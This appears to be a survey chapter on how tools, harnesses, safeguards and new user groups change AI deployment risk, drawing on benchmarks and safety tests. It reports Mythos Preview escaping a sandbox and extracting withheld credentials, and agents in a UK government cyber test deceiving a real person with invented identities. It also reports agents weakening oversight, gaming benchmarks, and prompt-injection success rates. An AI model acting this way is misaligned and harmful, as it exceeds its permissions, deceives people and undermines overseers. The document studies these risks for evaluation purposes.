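Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access to get one universal measure of risk. They argue that different harms have different causes, and that a person can misuse a system that has very little autonomy. Adding up the risks of separate scenarios avoids this problem but still requires numbers for each one. This method suits frequent, measurable harms such as prompt injection. For rare catastrophes, it mainly helps reviewers ask which factor a change would affect.

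### The assumptions that new affordances break

An assessment of a chat model depends on assumptions about what the model reads, who acts on its answers and how long it works. Which of these assumptions stop being true depends on which new tools and permissions the model is given.

When a model can read outside material, the assumption that all its text comes from the user no longer holds, as with the browser assistant. In the payment example, this access creates the 1,000 opportunities for harm. Access to outside material can also undermine a safety claim that depends on the model lacking certain knowledge. Some developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that this protection can fail if someone supplies the knowledge while the model is running or through fine-tuning.

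When a model gains access to accounts, evaluators can no longer assume that a person will decide whether to act on its answers, so each failure causes greater loss. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that most current tests resemble questionnaires, which suit language models better than agents. A model's written answer about whether it would delete a file is weak evidence of what it will do when it can delete one.

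A tool may also allow more than its name suggests. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector lets an agent read proposed changes and commit its own code. The paper therefore recommends assessing the actions a system can take as well as the tools it has.

A model that can run code can write new tools for itself, so a list of its tools no longer describes everything it can do. Models can sometimes use narrower tools to run code too. For example, early versions of Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code through a file-editing tool. In several cases they also inspected the memory of running programs to obtain credentials that Anthropic had withheld. An assessor who checked only which tools the model was given would have missed these capabilities.

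A model with memory no longer starts each conversation afresh. One encounter with hostile text can poison its saved notes and create opportunities for harm in many later tasks. Sharkey and colleagues note that auditors can check a fixed document collection once, but must keep checking one that grows while the system runs.

Longer unattended runs mean that nobody necessarily checks one step before the next begins. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a five-level scale for this kind of autonomy:

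| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Responds only to direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within one turn, with human confirmation |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for extended periods with authority over outside actions |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, create subagents or change its own deployment |

Under the proposal, levels 3 and 4 push a system towards a stricter tier of control than its capability scores alone would suggest. One reason is that small risks accumulate over long tasks. If each step had a hypothetical, independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 1% of ten-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks would include a failure. Real steps are not independent, so results from short tests cannot simply be scaled up this way. Long runs are also difficult to test directly. Anthropic had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked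 computers in its automated audits, so when it first used early versions of Mythos Preview internally, it did not realise how severe their reckless actions could be.

Running many copies can increase use beyond what the assessment assumed. Ten times as many tasks bring roughly ten times as many opportunities for failure, and copies with the same weights are likely to fall for the same trick. The formula may give the correct average without reflecting the danger of many failures at once. A bank can deal with 50 fraudulent payments over a year more easily than 50 in an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about institutions that depend on shared models, whose failures may be correlated.

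Another common assumption is that human approvals will catch some of the model's mistakes. In the payment example, reviewers who stopped four out of five fraudulent payments would reduce the $25,000 loss to $5,000, and removing them would bring it back to $25,000. How many mistakes reviewers catch depends on how carefully they check each request. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that someone who must approve every action can become a rubber stamp. If that has already happened, removing the approval step would change the risk little.

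Automatic monitoring often replaces human approvals, but it may be too slow. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how quickly agents act. They also found that the public documents they studied named someone with authority to expand a deployment but nobody with authority to restrict it.

When a developer offers fine-tuning access, it can no longer assume that people will use the weights it tested. Offering the access is a deployment change, but each customer who fine-tunes the model changes the model itself. Even a little training can have a large effect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in the original training. They suggest that developers test fine-tuned versions before deciding whether to offer access.

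### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that it rarely makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe in itself. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the linked page or attached file, which the model is never given. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences.

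They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Much of the relevant information is already online, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and spread it. Most of the attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to legitimate researchers.

An attempt to make a model safer can also expand what it has access to. For example, a developer could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access it needs for its task, and would create a new risk of leaking personal data.

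The argument is mainly about misuse. Its authors say it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule favoring either is unhelpful. The framework of Sharkey and colleagues suggests a stronger reply, that affordances cannot release a capability the system doesn't have. On this view, a model's capability sets the limit on the harm any deployment can cause.

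The formula supports Narayanan and Kapoor's basic point. R can't be calculated without specifying the affordances and users, and in the payment example the same model had an expected loss of $25,000 in one deployment and zero in another. Their phishing example also fits the formula. Many models can write a convincing email, so switching models barely changes the attacker's chance of success, but a filter that blocks the link reduces it whichever model is used.

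But the model can make a large difference within a fixed deployment. Halving the rate at which it obeyed hostile text halved the loss in the payment example, and Anthropic's browser tests showed an actual drop of this kind between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. A phishing attacker hides the purpose of the email from the model, but in a prompt injection the model sees both the user's request and the hostile text, so it can learn to notice that they conflict.

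The argument from capability is strongest when a model cannot cause a harm at all. If a model could not find security flaws with any tools or instructions, it could not cause harm that way in any deployment, and reviewers could apply the finding to new ones. But this is hard to establish because behavioural tests cannot prove that a capability is absent, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. A database, a tool or fine-tuning may also supply what the model lacks. Once a model has some capability, reviewers can infer little from its limit about how much harm a particular deployment will allow.

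A model's capability matters more if the model can use it to gain further access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can reach the outside world only through a terminal used by researchers. If the system were capable enough, it might persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such scenarios because they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

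A model may not need persuasion, though. When a tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a restricted computer, it found a way to gain broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. In a harder test, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date environment. Strict limits on tools and permissions can therefore work even against a very capable model, but developers need to retest them as models improve.

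The dispute also affects what governments should regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an individual model is a poor target because capabilities and risks increasingly depend on scaffolding and the computing power used to run the system, as well as the model. It also warns that rules based on use can be just as burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer to strengthen society's defences, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help briefly. They expect the benefit to be short-lived because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

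Cullen's position fits the formula best of these, because a developer can reduce several factors at once. In the payment example, the better model and the $50 limit together reduce the expected loss to $1,250, half the loss with the limit alone.

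## Experiments that change the tools or the scaffold and keep the model fixed

Researchers can measure part of the effect of a new tool or scaffold by running the same weights in two deployments and comparing the results. Most of these experiments measure capability, usually as the share of tasks a system completes. Fewer measure behaviour, such as whether an agent carries out a harmful request.

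### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test runs the same weights on the same tasks and varies one feature of the deployment. Testing each of several models with each of several scaffolds is better still, because evaluators can then compare the effect of a new scaffold with the effect of a new model and see whether a scaffold that helps one model also helps another.

Keeping the weights fixed can be difficult. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers change the weights behind an unchanged model name without notice. Services that resell access to many models may also supply a version with lower-precision weights. Two runs a month apart may therefore use different models.

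Changing only one thing is also difficult, because a scaffold controls several things at once. It determines the model's instructions and tools, how much of its earlier work the model sees, and when to retry or stop. A scaffold can even contain some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer-service scaffold after they found that it leaked test data.

Small tests are noisy as well. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a comparison on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score by 0.267, or four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks.

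### Early estimates of gains without retraining

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. The results came from many different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and a 10% gain on a maths benchmark isn't comparable with a 10% gain on a general-knowledge one. The review therefore converted each gain into training computation, in four steps:

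1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as five times the training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, so they could often give only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was more than 20.

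| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Did the weights change? | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 | Yes | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser | Over 13 | Yes | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | No | 5 to 50 times higher |
| A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | No | 10 times higher |
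| LATS, a scaffold for agents, on coding | Over 10 | No | About 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Toolformer and WebGPT needed fine-tuning to use their tools, so their figures reflect changes to both the model and its deployment. The techniques in the other three rows kept the weights fixed. Their gains came from better instructions and more computation at the time of use, rather than from access to anything new.

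The measure also doesn't work for some affordances, such as a connection to an inbox. No amount of training would let a model read today's email without that connection, so step 3 has no answer. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in their individual estimates, and many of the gains applied only to a narrow kind of task. Their review is best read as early evidence that cheap changes after training could matter a great deal.

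### Models and scaffolds on one scale

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was an early attempt to compare many combinations of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks with several scaffolds, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer, reduced accuracy in most of the runs that tested it.

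Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, built a much larger grid, with eight models and 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in two harnesses. One was Terminus-2, which gives every model the same command line and little else. The other was the harness made by the model's own developer: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The researchers made three attempts in each setting and then fitted this equation:

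score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark difficulty + error

The model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the harness effects spanned 0.087. By this measure, the choice of model mattered 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness.

That ratio depends heavily on which models are in the grid. The range of 0.451 runs from GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the companies' strongest models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), the range was only 0.106, not much more than the range for harnesses. A company choosing between leading models may therefore gain almost as much from a better harness as from a better model.

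The effect of the harness also differed by company. Moving from Terminus-2 to the developer's own harness added about 0.087 for OpenAI's models, 0.042 for Anthropic's and 0.005 for Google's. Every model ran in both harnesses, so the comparisons use the same weights.

The equation adds the two effects, so it cannot represent a harness that helps one model and hurts another. Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this happens. They selected 82 difficult tasks and ran each of nine models on every task once per harness. Eight of the models were not in the first grid. The six models from other companies used Claude Code as the alternative to Terminus-2.

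| Model | Terminus-2 | Other harness | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 28.0% (Codex) | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 20.7% (Claude Code) | +4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 13.4% (Gemini CLI) | +2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.8% | 8.5% (Claude Code) | −1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5% | 6.1% (Claude Code) | −2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.1% | 3.7% (Claude Code) | −2 |

A change of one or two tasks could easily be chance, and even GPT-5.5's gain comes from only seven tasks. Part of that gain probably came from tools, because Terminus-2 has no built-in web or image tools. But the other harnesses also reduced the share of attempts that ran out of time, from 42% to 26% on matched tasks. The test cannot show how much each difference contributed.

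Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether such tests can rank models at all. They reanalysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a ranking would hold up under new test conditions. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark cannot exceed

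V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) / n]

V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, V(interaction) is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances were equal, the maximum reliability would be 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.9 with nine, no matter how many tasks were used.

The rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 depending on the benchmark. The rankings of the models alone ranged in reliability from 0.148 to 0.841. A test result can therefore be good evidence about the tested system but poor evidence about the same model in another scaffold.

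Hardy and colleagues also found that models and scaffolds were about equally likely to account for more of the lasting variation in scores. This looks less favourable to models than Shi and colleagues' 5.2 to 1, but the two grids differ. The leaderboard included scaffolds built for single benchmarks, while Shi and colleagues used only general-purpose harnesses. The leaderboard also left many combinations of model and scaffold untested, so its estimates are less certain.

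Averages can hide changes on individual tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds changed results on particular tasks more than models did. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an evaluator may care less about an average than about whether the system can complete one specific step.

### A new scaffold compared with a new model generation

CORE-Bench Hard allows a direct comparison between the effects of changing the scaffold and moving to the next model generation. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent receives the code from a scientific paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. In December 2025 the leaderboard team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one that uses Claude Code.

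| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

For the Sonnet models, changing the scaffold affected scores about as much as moving to the next model generation. Sonnet 4.5, released four months after Sonnet 4, scored 11.1 points higher in CORE-Agent and 15.6 points higher in Claude Code. These comparisons are imperfect because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the CORE-Agent scores, 33.3% for Sonnet 4 and 44.4% for Sonnet 4.5, under a higher reasoning setting.

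Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far higher in Claude Code. Neither the new model nor the new scaffold improved the score alone, but together they raised it from 51.1% to 77.8%. The interaction between model and scaffold was 44.4 percentage points, or 20 of the 45 tasks. If Opus 4.5 had been tested only in CORE-Agent, it would have seemed less capable than Opus 4.1.

The team later corrected grading errors that affected nine tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code by another 17 points, to 95%, with no change to the scaffold.

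An older model showed effects of similar size on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with much more, a gain of 29 points. By comparison, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4, an upgrade of more than one generation, raised the score in one scaffold from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 24 points.

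On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the SWE-bench family, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that papers often present gains of only 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller effects. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by between 0 and 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. Harnesses differed much more in how many tokens (the units of text that models process) they used for each task solved, with one using up to 40 times as many.

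Researchers also disagree about whether a new scaffold changes how models rank. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which scores shifted but rankings stayed stable. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed. It also cites an experiment by Starace in which the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better.

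Changing the scaffold seems to affect results most when one of the scaffolds suits the model or the task badly, and less when both are mature products for the same kind of work. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction to an old result. When OpenAI carried over Astra's biology rating to dots, the model was 0.072 below the threshold on the closest test. Differences of that size between scaffolds are common on other benchmarks, although none of these studies measured them for biological weapons.

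### Whether a model that answers safely also acts safely

A direct test would give the same model the same harmful request twice, once in a chat window and once with the tools to carry it out. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) studied the condition with tools.

The paper divides an agent system into three parts. The model takes in text and produces more text and requests for action. The harness determines which actions the model can request, carries out the permitted ones and returns the results. The environment is whatever those actions change, such as a set of files or a database.

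The benchmark places an agent in a simulated office, with three tools for listing, reading and writing files. In 135 of its 157 scenarios, a user asks for several ordinary edits and later for a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a company's release process. The other 22 contain only harmless requests. Scoring depends on whether the file ends up in an unsafe state, not on what the agent wrote in its reply.

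Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 risky cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The average rate across models was 93.3% in scenarios about loss of control, which mostly involve weakening some form of oversight. Even the more cautious models usually complied in these scenarios, perhaps because a request to edit an approval setting may look like routine administration.

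Attacks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.9% of cases on a separate text-only chat benchmark, but in 40% of the scenarios in that category here. Some of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, since the two benchmarks use different requests and styles of attack. The 40% also comes from few cases, because only 30 scenarios cover that category and two others.

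Bisconti and colleagues then moved four of the models into other harnesses. An agent that does nothing would look perfectly safe by the attack success rate, so they also calculated a safe agency score:

safe agency = benign success × (benign change − unsafe change)

Benign success is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed correctly, and benign change is the share in which it edited the file at all. Unsafe change is the share of risky cases in which it made the dangerous edit. If the bracket is negative, the score is zero.

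| Model | Harness | Attack success | Safe agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Original | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Original | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 69.8% |

OpenAI's model appeared much safer in the Codex harness, but it also almost stopped making harmless edits. The changes for Haiku and GLM were small enough that they could be due to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's attack success rate stayed above 90% in all three of its harnesses.

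In this test, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. But every harness let the agent edit the files, so the experiment never varied the access that made the harm possible. Without write access, all nine models would have scored zero. The result suggests that a model's propensity can carry over between harnesses that offer similar actions, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour in chat predicts what it will do with tools.

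Session length also seemed to matter. Dangerous requests succeeded more often when they came between the third and tenth turns than when they came first. The early and late requests belonged to different scenarios, so this is weaker evidence than testing the same request at different turns would have given.

Some failures appear only when a model has tools. In the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card and others that searched online for a benchmark's answers instead of doing the task.

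An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build up their own memories and tools as they work. The agents sometimes reused unsafe tools or learned to satisfy the measure of success rather than the purpose of the task, and safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. But agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed no clear loss of safety, so more exposure to outside material doesn't necessarily make an agent behave worse.

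### Unauthorised actions during UK government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that some of the agents in a routine cyber evaluation had targeted real people and organisations outside the test. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the evaluation on 28 July 2026 (*Incident Report*, 2026).

The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges over four days. It records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all unsuccessful and none known to have caused harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the exercise involved seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of the attempts.

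*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to measure the most they could do. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. OpenAI, however, said that its agents had broken the rules on internet access. These accounts leave some doubt about how clear the limits were.

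The incident required internet access, since the same weights on a closed network could not have reached anyone outside. But AISI was not running an experiment on access, and there were no matched attempts with the internet off or the filters on. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore doesn't measure how much internet access or removing the filters added. It also isn't an estimate for ordinary products, which normally keep their filters. The model mattered too, because most of the actions came from one of the seven models.

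This incident is still useful for deciding what to reassess because it shows that agents with internet access can involve people who never agreed to take part, even when the assigned task is artificial.

### Prompt injection before and after safeguards

Prompt injection tests measure the effect of safeguards most clearly, because developers can repeat the same attacks with and without the safeguards. Anthropic tested four models in its browser extension, each with no safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. The simulated attacker adapted its approach and combined several techniques already known to work.

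The published figures come from different tests, so only the two rates within each row of this table are comparable.

| Test | What changed | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Safeguards | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | Safeguards | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude in Chrome, no added safeguards | Model, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | 17.6% | 3.8% |
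| General test by the security company Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Model, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 5.5% | 2.0% |

The safeguards in the first test halved the success rate, but those in the second helped much less against an attacker who could keep trying. The number of attempts matters because a single attempt usually fails. Without safeguards, one attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded only 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have had about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once within 12 attempts. The actual rate was still below 80% after 200, so some scenarios must have resisted repeated attacks much better than others.

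The largest proportional reduction in the table came from a new model. The Decoder, which reported the Gray Swan results, also reported that no attack on browser agents using Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing which defences a product has.

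Opus 4.6 did far worse on injection tests in the graphical interface with safeguards than in a coding environment without them. A company that moves a model from a coding environment to a graphical interface therefore needs a new injection test, even if it adds safeguards at the same time.

### Which comparisons isolate the deployment change

| Comparison | What else differed | Does it isolate a deployment change? |
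|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 and the developer's own harness | Tools, instructions and stopping rules changed together | Yes, but only as a bundle |
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and in Claude Code | Anthropic may have trained the model to suit Claude Code | Yes, for that model |
| Toolformer or WebGPT and a model without tools | Fine-tuning | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in two harnesses in *Boiling the Frog* | The agent's willingness to edit any file | Yes, but both harnesses gave write access |
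| Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards | Nothing reported | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 in coding and graphical environments | Extended thinking and the type of task | Only partly |
| AISI's July 2026 tests | No matched attempts under other conditions | No |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 in the browser | The weights | No, it isolates the model change |

New agent products often come with newly trained models, as ChatGPT agent did in 2025. A company that compares such a product with its previous chat assistant therefore measures the combined effect of the new model and the new tools. To separate the two effects, it would also have to run the new model without the agent's tools and the old model with them.

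A model's training can affect how much it gains from a new scaffold, even though its weights stay fixed during the test. The leaderboard team suspects that Anthropic tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. If so, the new scaffold did produce Opus 4.5's 35.6-point gain, but partly because Anthropic had trained the model to use it well. Another company's model might gain much less from the same scaffold.

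Newer models may also need less help from a scaffold. The survey of agent design reports that GPT-4o's scores on software tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the second range combines two models, and high scores leave less room for differences. On CORE-Bench, by contrast, the newest model gained the most from a change of scaffold. The leaderboard team's other explanation is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Testing a new model with an old scaffold can therefore understate its ability, which is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities.

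Test settings also differ from real use, so results can err in either direction. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of the hardest tasks that reached human review because the tasks were broken. In one, an agent spent 36 hours waiting for an event that the software never triggered. Failures like this make systems look less capable than they are. *Boiling the Frog* used a simulated user and an isolated set of files, so its agents never encountered the interruptions, outside messages and second opinions that occur in a real office. AISI's tests were more permissive than most products.

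Developers have good evidence that a new scaffold can change capability as much as a new model generation does, but much less evidence about how individual permissions change behaviour. None of these studies starts with a model in a plain chat window and adds reading, writing, internet access and longer running times one by one, testing the same harmful requests at every stage. Such an experiment would show which permission changes the results most.

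## New groups of users and new purposes

An AI system can become riskier without gaining a tool or permission if different people start using it or the same people start using it for something else. In the formula for expected loss, the model and its affordances stay the same and only the users change.

### How a new population changes risk

The same answer can do more harm to some people than to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot recommends a dangerously strict diet in one of every 1,000 conversations about food, or 1,000 times in a million conversations. If the advice seriously harms one in 10,000 of the people who get it, the expected number of cases is 0.1. If the users have eating disorders and the advice seriously harms one in 100 of those who get it, the expected number is 10, even though the chatbot gives the advice just as often.

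New users may also ask for different things. Office staff will rarely ask an assistant about chest pain, so a test set built from office tasks may not include such a question, even though patients using the same assistant will ask many.

A new use may also bring far more users, and safeguards that depend on staff may not keep up. If a reviewer can read 500 flagged conversations a week, a company needs two reviewers for 1,000 a week and 2,400 for 1.2 million.

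### Rare failures at a billion users

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes 10,000 tests and a billion users who each have one conversation a week.

| Failure rate | Chance that testers see it at least once | Failures per week in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
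| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |

Even if a model passed all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a billion conversations a week, that would be 300,000 failures a week. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. A result that was reassuring for a trial with 1,000 users can therefore be very weak evidence about a product with a billion users.

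The people most at risk can also be too rare to show up in a small sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 1,000 users would have about a 22% chance of including none of them. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week.

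| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the October 2025 shares still hold, but OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. The rows cannot be added together, because one person can show several signs, and they are not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

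OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, checked them with outside clinicians and then searched real traffic for matches. It accepted some false positives in order to find more of the real cases. Because real cases are so rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. For example, if 0.05% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 0.145% of all users, almost the figure OpenAI published. OpenAI did not give its detector's error rates or explain whether it had corrected for them. Missed conversations would lower the estimate.

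Since ordinary traffic contains so few of these conversations, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. This method finds failures that a random sample would miss, but the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, so multiplying it by 1.2 million would not estimate how many people get a poor response each week. If the real rate were 1%, and each of those people had one such conversation a week, 12,000 of them would get a poor response each week.

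The update mainly changed the model, but OpenAI introduced the new tests because of how people were using the product. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. Hundreds of millions of people had used earlier models whose standard safety tests included neither.

### Children and teenagers

Almost 20% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency.

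Many people in this group were already using such products before OpenAI introduced protections for them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan, previewed that September, that included stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services and a way for users to add trusted contacts. OpenAI also began to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. As a result, a test of ChatGPT's default model no longer shows what a distressed user will receive. Testers also have to check whether the system detects the distress and switches models.

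In late 2025, Tech Digest reported that OpenAI was strengthening its parental controls and age detection. On a large service, age detection errors can affect many people. If 5% of a billion users were minors and the system mistook one in ten of them for adults, five million minors would get the adult settings. A stricter system would misclassify fewer minors but wrongly restrict more adults.

Critics point to suicide more than any other harm. The Australian Psychological Society reported one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. An allegation does not establish what caused a death, and neither do the overall figures. OpenAI's October results covered the relevant subjects, but the company did not report them separately for teenagers, so a parent could not tell from them whether the safeguards work as well for a 14-year-old as for an adult.

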